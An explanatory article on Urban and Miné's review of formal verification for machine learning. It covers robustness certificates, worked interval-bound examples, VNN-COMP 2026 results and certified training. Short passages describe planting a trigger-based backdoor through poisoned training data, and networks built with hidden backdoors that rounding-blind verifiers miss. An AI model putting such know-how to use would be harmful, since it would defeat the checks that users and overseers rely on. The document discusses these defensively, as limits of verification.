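# Urban and Miné on the limits of formal robustness guarantees for machine learning

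## What did Urban and Miné review, and what is a robustness certificate?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system has a stated property. Engineers have used it for decades on hardware and conventional software, especially where a fault could kill people. Machine learning is harder to verify because nobody writes the rules that a trained model follows. A training procedure sets thousands or millions of numerical weights from examples, and no line of the resulting program corresponds to a requirement that a reviewer could check. Trained models can also fail when their input barely changes. An image classifier, for example, may give a different answer after a change that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and most formal work on machine learning so far tries to prove that no such example exists near one particular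 input.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, by the Paris computer scientists Urban and Miné (2021), describes the methods that existed by April 2021, compares their strengths and limits, and identifies what was missing. Both specialise in abstract interpretation, a theory for analysing programs by computing with simple sets that contain all their possible values. In *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, Urban (2024) lists a doctorate at the École Normale Supérieure, a postdoctoral post at ETH Zurich and, since 2019, a position at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Miné is a professor at Sorbonne Université and designs tools that automatically infer properties of software using provably safe approximations. They still write together on abstract interpretation, and Miné's laboratory, LIP6, lists a joint paper for the 2026 Static Analysis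 Symposium.

Urban and Miné deposited the review as a working paper in the French archive HAL on 7 April 2021, and a version dated 22 April followed. Airbus and the European Research Council supported part of the work, the latter through a grant named MOPSA. The survey follows what Urban and Miné call the machine learning pipeline, in which people collect and prepare data, train a model on it, and put the finished model into use. Nearly all the methods they found apply to finished models, and they found little for data preparation or training. The great majority of the methods for finished models apply to neural networks. They knew of only one for support vector machines, an older type of classifier, and a small but growing number for ensembles of decision trees.

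### The standard from avionics

Before discussing machine learning, Urban and Miné describe how the aircraft industry checks ordinary software, as a benchmark for what a mature method should deliver. Software on board an airliner needs approval from a certification authority, and developers usually seek it by following DO-178C, an international standard from December 2011. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) treats the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one. DO-178C sets out objectives for each process in the software's life, activities that satisfy them, and the evidence a developer must produce. A supplement, DO-333, adapts the objectives to formal methods. According to NASA's *DO 333 case studies*, the agency expected developers to need more guidance than the supplement gives, and commissioned Boeing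 and Rockwell Collins to produce examples.

Urban and Miné point out that these rules require formal methods to be sound, and that a proof about source code counts for the binary that runs only if the compilation process is also certified.

The industry turned to proof as much to cut costs as to improve safety. In *Formalise to automate*, the Airbus paper on which the review draws, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues put verification at about 70% of development costs and rising, with most of the work done by hand. They aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. The tools they use depend on one another. Frama-C proves that a single C function meets a written contract, but it assumes that the program has no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflows. Astrée, a static analyser (a tool that examines code without running it), proves that this assumption holds for the whole program.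 CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, then ensures that what holds for the source code also holds for the binary. Brahmi and colleagues set a target of settling more than 95% of proof goals without human help, which Urban and Miné report as a result.

The main example is Astrée, which École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes as a tool that signals every possible run-time error, such as a division by zero or an array index out of bounds, and occasionally raises a false alarm, a warning about an error that cannot happen. In November 2003, Astrée proved the absence of run-time errors in the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC with no false alarms. False alarms matter at this scale because even one per hundred operations would leave engineers with 1,000 warnings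 to resolve by other means in a program with 100,000 operations. Urban and Miné write that by 2021 the tool could handle programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

From this practice, Urban and Miné draw two requirements for any method of verifying safety-critical software. It must be sound, including for the rounded arithmetic that computers perform, and it must be automatic. This standard comes partly from their own work, since Miné co-wrote many of the papers on Astrée, and Airbus helped fund the review. Still, working aircraft software has met it.

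Machine learning fits the regime badly because training is highly non-deterministic, whereas certification calls for predictability and traceability. A trained model also comes only with probabilistic guarantees that depend on its training data. Aviation authorities had still not settled the matter five years after the review. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft process standard for aircraft products that contain AI. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency had published its first proposed AI rules the previous November and had not yet responded to public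 comments on them.

### What a certificate states

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple calculations. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. In a classifier, the last layer usually produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

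Any proof about a network needs a specification, the precise statement of the property in question, including the set of inputs it covers. For a collision-avoidance network the specification might forbid a certain manoeuvre over a range of aircraft positions and speeds. The specification behind most of the methods in the review is local robustness. Write f(x) for the network's answer on input x. The network is locally robust at a given input x₀, with perturbation radius ε, if

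f(x) = f(x₀) for every x such that ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

The L∞ distance ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value. For an image, this means all pixels may change at once, each independently by up to ε. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a given network has a stated property. Here, the property is that the formula is true for one x₀ and one ε. Verifiers usually work with the margin, which is the score of the network's answer minus the highest rival score. If the margin stays above zero over the whole region, the answer cannot change there.

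The formula doesn't require f(x₀) to be the right answer, so a network can be robust around an input it misclassifies. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. If a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and a verifier proves local robustness for 600 of those 900, its certified accuracy is 60%. This number means little without the radius, and it also depends on the verifier, since a more precise one can raise it without any change to the network.

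A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts with a proof or a counterexample. Urban and Miné recall that, for ordinary programs, Rice's theorem rules out a tool that decides correctness automatically for every program, so each tool gives up some automation, some generality or completeness. A ReLU network without loops is easier to verify because each ReLU is either on or off, so there are finitely many on/off patterns, and the network is a linear function within each one. This makes a complete method possible, though it can require a lot of computation.

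Complete methods typically encode the network and the negation of the specification (for local robustness, a margin of zero or less) as constraints and pass them to a solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the specification holds. The search is slow because of unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be negative or positive within the region. The solver has to consider two cases for each, so k unstable ReLUs produce up to 2ᵏ combinations. The other ReLUs need no search, because one whose input stays positive throughout the region copies that input, and one whose input stays negative outputs zero. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves all instances efficiently, and complete methods generally fail to scale to large networks.

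Incomplete methods avoid the search by computing a set that contains all the values the neurons can take but has a simpler shape than the exact set. This simpler set may be an interval for each neuron, or a polyhedron that also records how neurons vary together. If the specification holds for the simpler set, it also holds for the exact one, so the method is sound. If it fails for the simpler set, the failure may come only from values that the network never produces. The verifier then raises a false alarm or, at best, reports an inconclusive result.

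### A worked example

The simplest incomplete method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, IBP uses the smallest possible value of every input with a positive weight and the largest possible value of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the upper bound. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

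Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The network outputs A when the margin m is positive and B otherwise. At the input (1, 0), both neurons have the value 1, so m = 1 and the output is A.

Let ε = 0.2. Then x₁ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x₂ in [−0.2, 0.2]. The sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ both lie in [0.6, 1.4]. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs don't change them. Adding them and subtracting 1 gives m in [0.2, 1.8]. The lower bound is above zero, so this calculation is a certificate that all of the infinitely many inputs in the square get the answer A.

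With ε = 0.3, the same steps put h₁ and h₂ in [0.4, 1.6] and m in [−0.2, 2.2]. The lower bound on m is negative, so IBP cannot prove robustness. This is a false alarm, because the network is robust here. Both ReLUs still receive only positive inputs, so h₁ + h₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, and m = 2x₁ − 1, which lies in [0.4, 1.6]. The bound is too loose because IBP treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, though both depend on x₂. It adds their minimums, but h₁ reaches 0.4 only when x₂ = −0.3, and h₂ reaches 0.4 only when x₂ = +0.3.

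At ε = 0.6, the region contains the point (0.4, 0), where both neurons have the value 0.4 and m = −0.2, so the network outputs B. The robustness property is therefore false, and no sound method can certify this radius.

| ε | Input to each ReLU | Margin by IBP | True margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.2, 1.8] | [0.6, 1.4] | Certificate |
| 0.3 | [0.4, 1.6] | [−0.2, 2.2] | [0.4, 1.6] | False alarm |
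| 0.6 | [−0.2, 2.2] | [−1, 3.4] | [−0.2, 2.2] | Real counterexample |

For this network, IBP proves that the answer is stable for every radius below 0.25, but the answer is in fact stable for every radius below 0.5. Between those values IBP raises a false alarm, and IBP alone cannot distinguish a false alarm from a real instability.

The review describes two remedies, and both work here. One is to carry formulas in terms of the inputs instead of numbers, as the tool ReluVal does where it can. x₂ then cancels, which gives the exact margin. The other is to split the region. For ε = 0.3, the square can be split at x₂ = 0. On the half where x₂ is negative or zero, h₁ is at least 0.4 and h₂ at least 0.7, so m is at least 0.1. The other half is the mirror image, so two small proofs cover the whole square. A method that keeps splitting can close the gap that plain intervals leave, but the number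 of pieces makes it computationally demanding.

### The open challenges

Urban and Miné note that local robustness of a finished model is a narrow target. They argue that safe use in critical systems requires verification of the entire pipeline, and in 2021 they judged the field "still far away" from it. Their list of research directions follows the phases of that pipeline.

Data preparation comes first, and they consider its software the most fragile. Programmers tend to treat it as throwaway code, test it poorly and build in undocumented assumptions about the data. Mistakes can also go unnoticed because the final result may still look plausible. Urban had already worked with Peter Müller on an analysis that detects input data a program never uses. Urban and Miné call for similar methods to detect data used twice by accident and to trace where data came from, which matters when there are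 several sources. They also call for better ways to infer the undocumented assumptions in preparation code, which a tool could then use to generate data-cleaning code with a proof of safety.

The existing formal methods for training all aimed at robust training, which seeks models that withstand small perturbations. One form of this is certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case error within the perturbation radius. Urban and Miné want guarantees about the training process itself, such as a way to verify how the model's behaviour on some important range of inputs evolves during training. They also suggest working backwards from a desired property of the finished model to constraints on training that would enforce it, or that would give the model a structure that makes later proofs easier.

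The longest part of the list concerns deployed models. Perturbations within a fixed distance are convenient to specify, but a real application may need a complicated condition over an oddly shaped set of inputs, which existing abstractions may not suit. Urban and Miné think global robustness, which covers a whole input space rather than the area around one input, would suit safety-critical uses better. They also want proofs to cover unexpected inputs, since a model inside a larger system may receive meaningless data from a broken sensor. Some networks stand in for an existing exact reference model, and a verifier could compute the largest possible difference between their outputs. When a proof fails, knowing which group of neurons is responsible would help engineers repair and understand the network.

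The last two items on the list are gaps in the tools themselves. Few tools handled other architectures, such as recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into earlier layers. Most complete methods proved their results for exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at nearly every step.

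## What does a certificate of local robustness leave unproved?

A sound verifier's certificate proves that no input in the stated set changes the network's answer, however an attacker searches for one. Failed attacks don't prove this. In the two-input network of the worked example, with ε = 0.6, the inputs that get the answer B fill about 8% of the square. Someone who tried ten random points would miss them all about 45% of the time, and might conclude that the network is robust. An image has thousands of input values, and the inputs that change the answer can fill a far smaller share of its box.

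Better attacks follow the slope of the margin downhill instead of guessing, but they can also miss counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers planted counterexamples that such attacks struggle to find. Urban and Miné make the same point about adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data. Models trained this way typically withstand known attacks but have no guarantee against new ones.

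A certificate is much stronger evidence than passing every test, but only for the exact statement it proves, which concerns one set of inputs and one mathematical model of the network.

### Which changes the set contains

Digital images usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets every value change by at most two levels. If someone brightens a photograph by ten levels, a person sees the same picture, slightly brighter, but the certificate doesn't cover it because the change is five times larger than ε. A certificate with ε = 10/255 would cover the brightened photograph, but it would also have to cover every other pattern of changes up to ten levels. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, those patterns can change 3,072 values independently, whereas uniform brightening changes them all by the same amount. A network may fail on some of those other patterns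 even if it handles every change in brightness.

Urban and Miné ask for domain-specific properties over input sets that need not be convex. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Brightened copies of a picture form a convex set, since the average of two copies is another. Rotated copies don't, because averaging a digit turned left with the same digit turned right gives an image of two overlapping digits. Verifiers compute with intervals and polyhedra, which are convex, so they must either enclose the rotated copies in a larger set, which includes images that no rotation produces, or split the range of angles into many pieces. Some tools could already handle such changes by 2021, including DeepPoly, which the review describes as handling rotations between −45° and 65°.

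The set can also be too large, because an answer that is correct for the original image may be wrong near the edge of the box. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this on a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. For each of 100 test images, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the permitted 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

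At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The classifier kept the original label on 96% of the automated images, but it agreed with the labellers on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-made ones. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof behind the 87% is mathematically correct, but the box contains pictures of other digits.

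The radius explains much of this result. Pixel values here run from 0 for black to 1 for white. At ε = 0.5, a uniform grey image lies within that distance of every picture, so no classifier could be robust at that radius around two images that it assigns to different digits. At 0.4, black can rise to 0.4 and white can fall to 0.6, which is more than enough to redraw a digit. The radius of 2/255 often used for colour photographs is about fifty times smaller than 0.4, and changes of that size rarely alter what a person sees. The problem also occurs at moderate radii. Tramèr and colleagues found that digit classifiers trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on the altered images than an undefended model. They also cite a case in which a change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print.

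A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Given such a distance and one labelled example per class, a program could label every new image correctly by using the label of the nearest example. Nobody can expect to find such a distance in general, so any radius will leave out some harmless changes or let in some harmful ones.

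Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, object to "data as specification", their term for defining correct behaviour only by small regions around known examples. On the digit images, test images lie further from the nearest training image than adversarial examples do, so certified regions around the training images covered none of the test images. A new input in operation also has no certificate until someone runs the verifier on it.

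Geng and colleagues instead use the network's own neurons, recording for each digit which ones are consistently on or off across its training images. A verifier then tries to prove that every input with this activation pattern is classified as that digit, regardless of its distance from any known image. A neuron is included in the pattern if at least a share δ of the digit's training images agree on its state, so lowering δ can add neurons and make the pattern stricter. With δ = 1, 967 of the 980 test images of a zero matched the pattern for zero, but so did 20 images of other digits. With δ = 0.99, the counts fell to 775 and 1. They report that a verifiable pattern could cover up to 84% of test images. On a standard set of small photographs, requiring inputs to match the pattern as well as lie within a small distance let them prove robustness at radii up to ten times larger.

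These regions are much larger than the usual boxes, but the pattern comes from the network under test. The proof shows that the network's answers are consistent, which they can be even if the network has learned the wrong thing. One test image in the paper is labeled 7 but matches a verified pattern for 1. Geng and colleagues take this mismatch as a sign that the data are imperfect, but the proof cannot establish whether the label or the pattern is correct.

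Engineers can sometimes take the requirement from outside the network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) describes SpecTRA, a tool that observes older algorithms that experts trust, groups similar behaviour and turns it into specifications. It revealed previously unknown weaknesses in networks that choose video quality or control internet congestion. The method needs a trusted algorithm for the same job, and image recognition rarely has one.

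### Richer specifications since 2021

The annual competition VNN-COMP shows how much specifications have changed since the review. Its 2026 edition tested thirteen tools on 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Many instances still check standard robustness within a box around an input, but several benchmarks are based on real-world changes.

MetaRoom uses a dense three-dimensional map of a room to compute what a robot's camera would see as it moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The verifier receives the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. These bounds turn a motion with one degree of freedom into a box with 5,376 independent values. If the map is accurate, a proof for the box covers the real motion. But the box also contains many images that no camera position would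 produce, and a working robot's camera moves by far more than a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another benchmark tests digits under shear, the slant that turns upright letters into italics. Its designers trained a generative model, G, that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces a slanted version of x. They joined G to a classifier C. For a digit with label y and a ball Z of permitted values for z, the property is

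C(G(x, z)) = y for every z in Z

This is a proof about generated images. To extend it to real slanted digits, one would also have to show that each of them equals G(x, z) for some z in Z, because the certificate does not cover real images that the generator cannot produce. If the generator produces unrealistic images, the verifier may also reject a good classifier because of an image that would never occur in practice. Shear has an exact geometric definition, so one could at least measure the mismatch between generated and real images. Learned generators are most attractive for effects like fog or dirt on a lens, which have no comparable formula to check against.

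The safeNLP benchmark raises a similar difficulty for text. It contains two small networks, one for recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and one for medical queries. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. A separate language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the specification is the smallest box containing them all. A rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and most points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the model that turns sentences into numbers.

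Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this distance between meaningful objects and the numbers a network receives the embedding gap. It exists even for a yes-or-no input encoded as 1 or 0. Restricting the verifier to those two values means considering separate cases, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of such inputs. Most people therefore allow any value from 0 to 1, including meaningless ones such as 0.97. Cordeiro and colleagues split a proof about a complete program into three parts. A robustness certificate supplies only the first, which proves a property of the network. The second shows that this gives the desired property for real objects once the encoding and decoding steps are included, and the third shows that the surrounding program is then safe.

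Specifications are easier to justify where engineers know the physics. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining useful life from sensor readings. Some of the properties specified for these networks require the estimate to move in only one direction as the readings shift by 5 to 20% from a given point. Others require it to stay in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. Neither kind depends on whether two inputs look alike to a person, so these benchmarks come close to the domain-specific properties that Urban and Miné asked for.

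Until 2026 the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, made some of these properties awkward to write. Version 1.0 could describe only one network with one input and one output, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics could fill a couple of thousand lines of code. That version also lacked a formal definition, and tools accepted slightly different dialects. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) define the syntax and meaning of a new version and check the definitions in Agda, a program for checking proofs. A query in this language describes the counterexample that the verifier should look for.

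Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, or several copies of the same one. Monotonicity needs this because it compares two runs: if x is at most x′, then f(x) must be at most f(x′). Users can also compare a network with a retrained or compressed version of itself. Previously they had to merge the networks into a single file, so they verified a file that they would not deploy. Version 2.0 also lets users place conditions on neurons in the hidden layers, as activation patterns require. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track had a 2.0 version in 2026.

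Even with a better specification language, someone has to decide which inputs a specification should cover. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that it should cover the inputs the network will receive in operation, and that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. The usual substitute is the union of small regions around the training examples, to which the objection of Geng and colleagues applies.

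### The program that runs

A certificate applies to a mathematical function that the deployed program only approximates. Computers usually store a network's numbers in 32-bit floating-point form, which keeps about seven significant digits. In this arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A network computes many long sums, and their results can likewise depend on the order in which the terms are added.

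By 2021 DeepPoly and some other incomplete tools accounted for this rounding, using a technique Miné developed, but most complete methods did not. Cordeiro and colleagues cite two groups who have exploited this omission. Jia and Rinard devised a search for inputs on which the running program violates a property that a verifier has proved for real numbers. Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden backdoors that verifiers miss if they ignore rounding.

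Allowing for rounding in the verifier may not be enough. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a proof about floating-point behaviour requires knowing the order of all operations, but ONNX, the file format in which verifiers usually receive networks, does not fix that order. The software that runs the network may choose among several algorithms for the same layer, merge layers to save time or spread a sum over many processors. Networks that use only integers avoid part of the problem, but they need different verification methods.

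VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the assumption explicit. Whoever writes a query can specify the network's number format or choose a type called "real". According to Roy and colleagues, anyone who chooses "real" explicitly allows the verifier to reason about exact real numbers and accepts that the result may be unsound for the running program. They included the option because many existing tools work this way, and they thought excluding them all would be equally undesirable.

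Rounding also makes it harder to check a claimed counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted inputs that violated the specification's limits by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove the original property while another found a counterexample just outside the permitted box, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then ran the network in one fixed software environment and checked its output. If the output met the conditions only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool received its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still come out differently in another environment.

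An error cost 150 points, against 10 for a correct answer. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result in the main track:

| Tool | Instances verified | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

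Not all of these are false proofs, because the organisers counted missing counterexamples in the same column. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. SobolBox's safety results are based on sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes those results as unsound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, made one error, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

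A verifier's clean record shows only that tests have found no errors. Where the right answer is unknown, the organisers of VNN-COMP can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SoundnessBench helps because it contains planted counterexamples, and another benchmark uses networks that encode 100 logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. The verifier Marabou can do this for some kinds of network, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have written a slower checker that uses exact arithmetic. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

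### Data and training

A certificate for a finished model does not verify the process that produced it. As an example of an unnoticed mistake in data preparation, Urban and Miné cite Herndon, Ash and Pollin, who found that a spreadsheet formula behind an influential economics paper on public debt had left out five countries.

Duplicated data show how such a mistake can mislead someone who relies on certificates. Take again a network with 600 certified images out of 1,000, and suppose that 200 of the test images were in the training set by accident, 190 of them among the 600. The verifier then certified only 410 of the 800 new images, or about 51%. All 600 proofs are still valid, but the 60% is no longer a sound estimate for future images, and a verifier given only the network and its test images cannot detect this. Wrong labels also inflate the score when the training and test sets share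 a labelling error, because a network that reproduces the error counts as correct and can be certified.

An attacker who can tamper with the training data may also plant a backdoor, for example by adding images with a small white square in one corner, all labelled with a class the attacker chose. Adding the square changes some pixels from black to white, an L∞ distance of 1. That is far outside a box of radius 2/255, so the network could pass every local robustness check on clean images and still output the attacker's class whenever the square appears.

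Certified training doesn't close these gaps, because it takes the training examples and their labels as given. A certificate also applies only to one set of weights. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so even retraining on the same data generally gives a different network, which engineers have to verify again.

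## Do proofs and certified training scale to accurate networks?

The time needed to verify a network depends less on its size than on how many of its ReLUs are unstable. Thirty unstable ReLUs allow more than a billion on/off combinations. A good solver can rule out many combinations at once, but because verification is NP-complete, no solver is likely to be fast on every network.

The logic puzzles in VNN-COMP 2026 show why. As Ladner and colleagues describe, each puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, and solving it means finding values that satisfy them all. The network that encodes a puzzle takes each variable as an input between 0 and 1. Half of the network checks the conditions, and the other half rejects any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. ReLUs can detect such inputs because, for example, x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 but positive in between. A verifier that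 was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a method that does. These networks have a single hidden layer, so even shallow networks can be hard to verify.

Verification was slow in practice too. In 2021 Urban and Miné reported that complete methods took hours on networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, while incomplete methods took minutes. A standard test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and only 300 neurons in six layers. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

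### Branch and bound

The best tools now use branch and bound, which combines a fast incomplete method with a search. The tool first computes a lower bound on the margin for the whole region. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. If not, the tool picks an unstable ReLU, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and computes a new bound for each. It keeps splitting the unresolved cases until it has proved them all or found a counterexample.

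Better bounds mean fewer splits. Interval bounds are often too loose, so these tools use linear ones, which place a straight line above each ReLU and another below it. If the input z of an unstable ReLU lies between l and u, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The tool can choose whichever slope gives the best final bound.

Take a single input x between −1 and 1, and the margin

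m = 0.6 − max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 0.5)

The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so the property holds. Both ReLUs are unstable. IBP combines the largest value of max(0, x), which is 1, with the smallest value of max(0, x − 0.5), which is 0, and gets a lower bound of −0.4. Linear bounds replace max(0, x) with the line (x + 1)/2 above it, and max(0, x − 0.5) with the line α(x − 0.5) below it. The best slope is α = 0.25, which gives a lower bound of −0.15, closer to the true minimum but still too low to prove the property.

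The tool then splits on max(0, x). When x is zero or negative, both ReLUs output zero and m = 0.6. When x is positive, max(0, x) equals x, and α = 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds without splitting on max(0, x − 0.5).

The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α step by step to improve the bound, much as training adjusts a network's weights. The β refers to a technique for adding the information from each split to the linear bounds. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many cases at once.

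SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entry, gives an idea of how much the search contributes. It looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, but never splits. In the main track it found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but completed far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, which may account for part of the gap.

### What the tools settled in 2026

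Teams in the competition chose among three cloud machines of equal cost, and ten of the thirteen took one with a single 24-gigabyte GPU. For ACAS Xu the organisers allowed 116 seconds per property. Three tools settled all 186 instances within that limit, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of the proofs. Its results on five image and control benchmarks show how unevenly this progress has spread:

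| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

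α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties it was given for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. A sufficiently small change leaves most ReLUs in the same state, even in a large network, so the result doesn't show that a verifier could handle VGGNet16 for changes of every size.

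Another benchmark separates size from difficulty more directly. Its designers rewrote each network in a set of existing problems so that it computed exactly the same function but had more unstable ReLUs. This made the properties harder to prove or disprove without changing whether they were true. The two leading tools still solved all 120 instances, while SuperSimple solved 52.

These counts cover only instances chosen by the people who proposed each benchmark, so they are not certified accuracies. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed images that a simple linear bound could already verify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images on which they had found a counterexample. The 123 proofs out of 200 are therefore for images deliberately chosen to be difficult.

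### Transformers

Transformers, the design behind current language models, remain much harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition have two and three layers and classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered test images correctly. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced a usual component to make verification feasible. Still, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances unresolved with ε = 1/255 and 100 seconds per image. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound results because it contains hardly any known counterexamples.

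Much of the difficulty comes from attention, the step in which a transformer computes how strongly each part of the input should influence the others. Attention uses the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Softmax isn't made of two linear pieces, as a ReLU is, so splitting it once leaves two problems that are still nonlinear.

In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) examine this problem for zonotopes, a family of symmetric polyhedra that many verifiers use because they require little computation. Zonotopes can't represent the effect of softmax precisely. A richer kind of set can, but computing bounds from it has required solvers that take exponential time, which is impractical for large models. Winninger et al. look for a faster method using Lagrangian duality, which bounds the answer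 to an optimisation problem without solving it exactly.

Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations need to fit the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on one GPU. They adapt two techniques, originally used to train large models, to spread this data over several GPUs. This allows larger networks to be verified, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases a complete verifier may have to search.

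*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a larger network, GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words). For 20 of 50 samples, the method certified that the model's highest-ranked next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input text change slightly (ε = 0.002).

This method gives a weaker guarantee than the certificates described so far because it multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but tests exposed unsound results, so they raised the factor to 2. The larger factor produced no unsound results in 450 tests, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the bound always holds.

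### Training a network for proof

Instead of improving the verifier, engineers can train the network so that it is easier to verify. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. With two classes and a margin m in favour of the correct one, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Robust training aims to reduce the worst value that this loss takes anywhere in the box around a training example. Computing that value exactly is as hard as verification, but two cheaper quantities enclose it:

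attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss

Adversarial training minimises the attack loss, which is the loss at the worst input that an attack finds. The IBP loss applies the same formula to IBP's lower bound on the margin. With two classes, an IBP loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means that the bound is positive and the example is certified.

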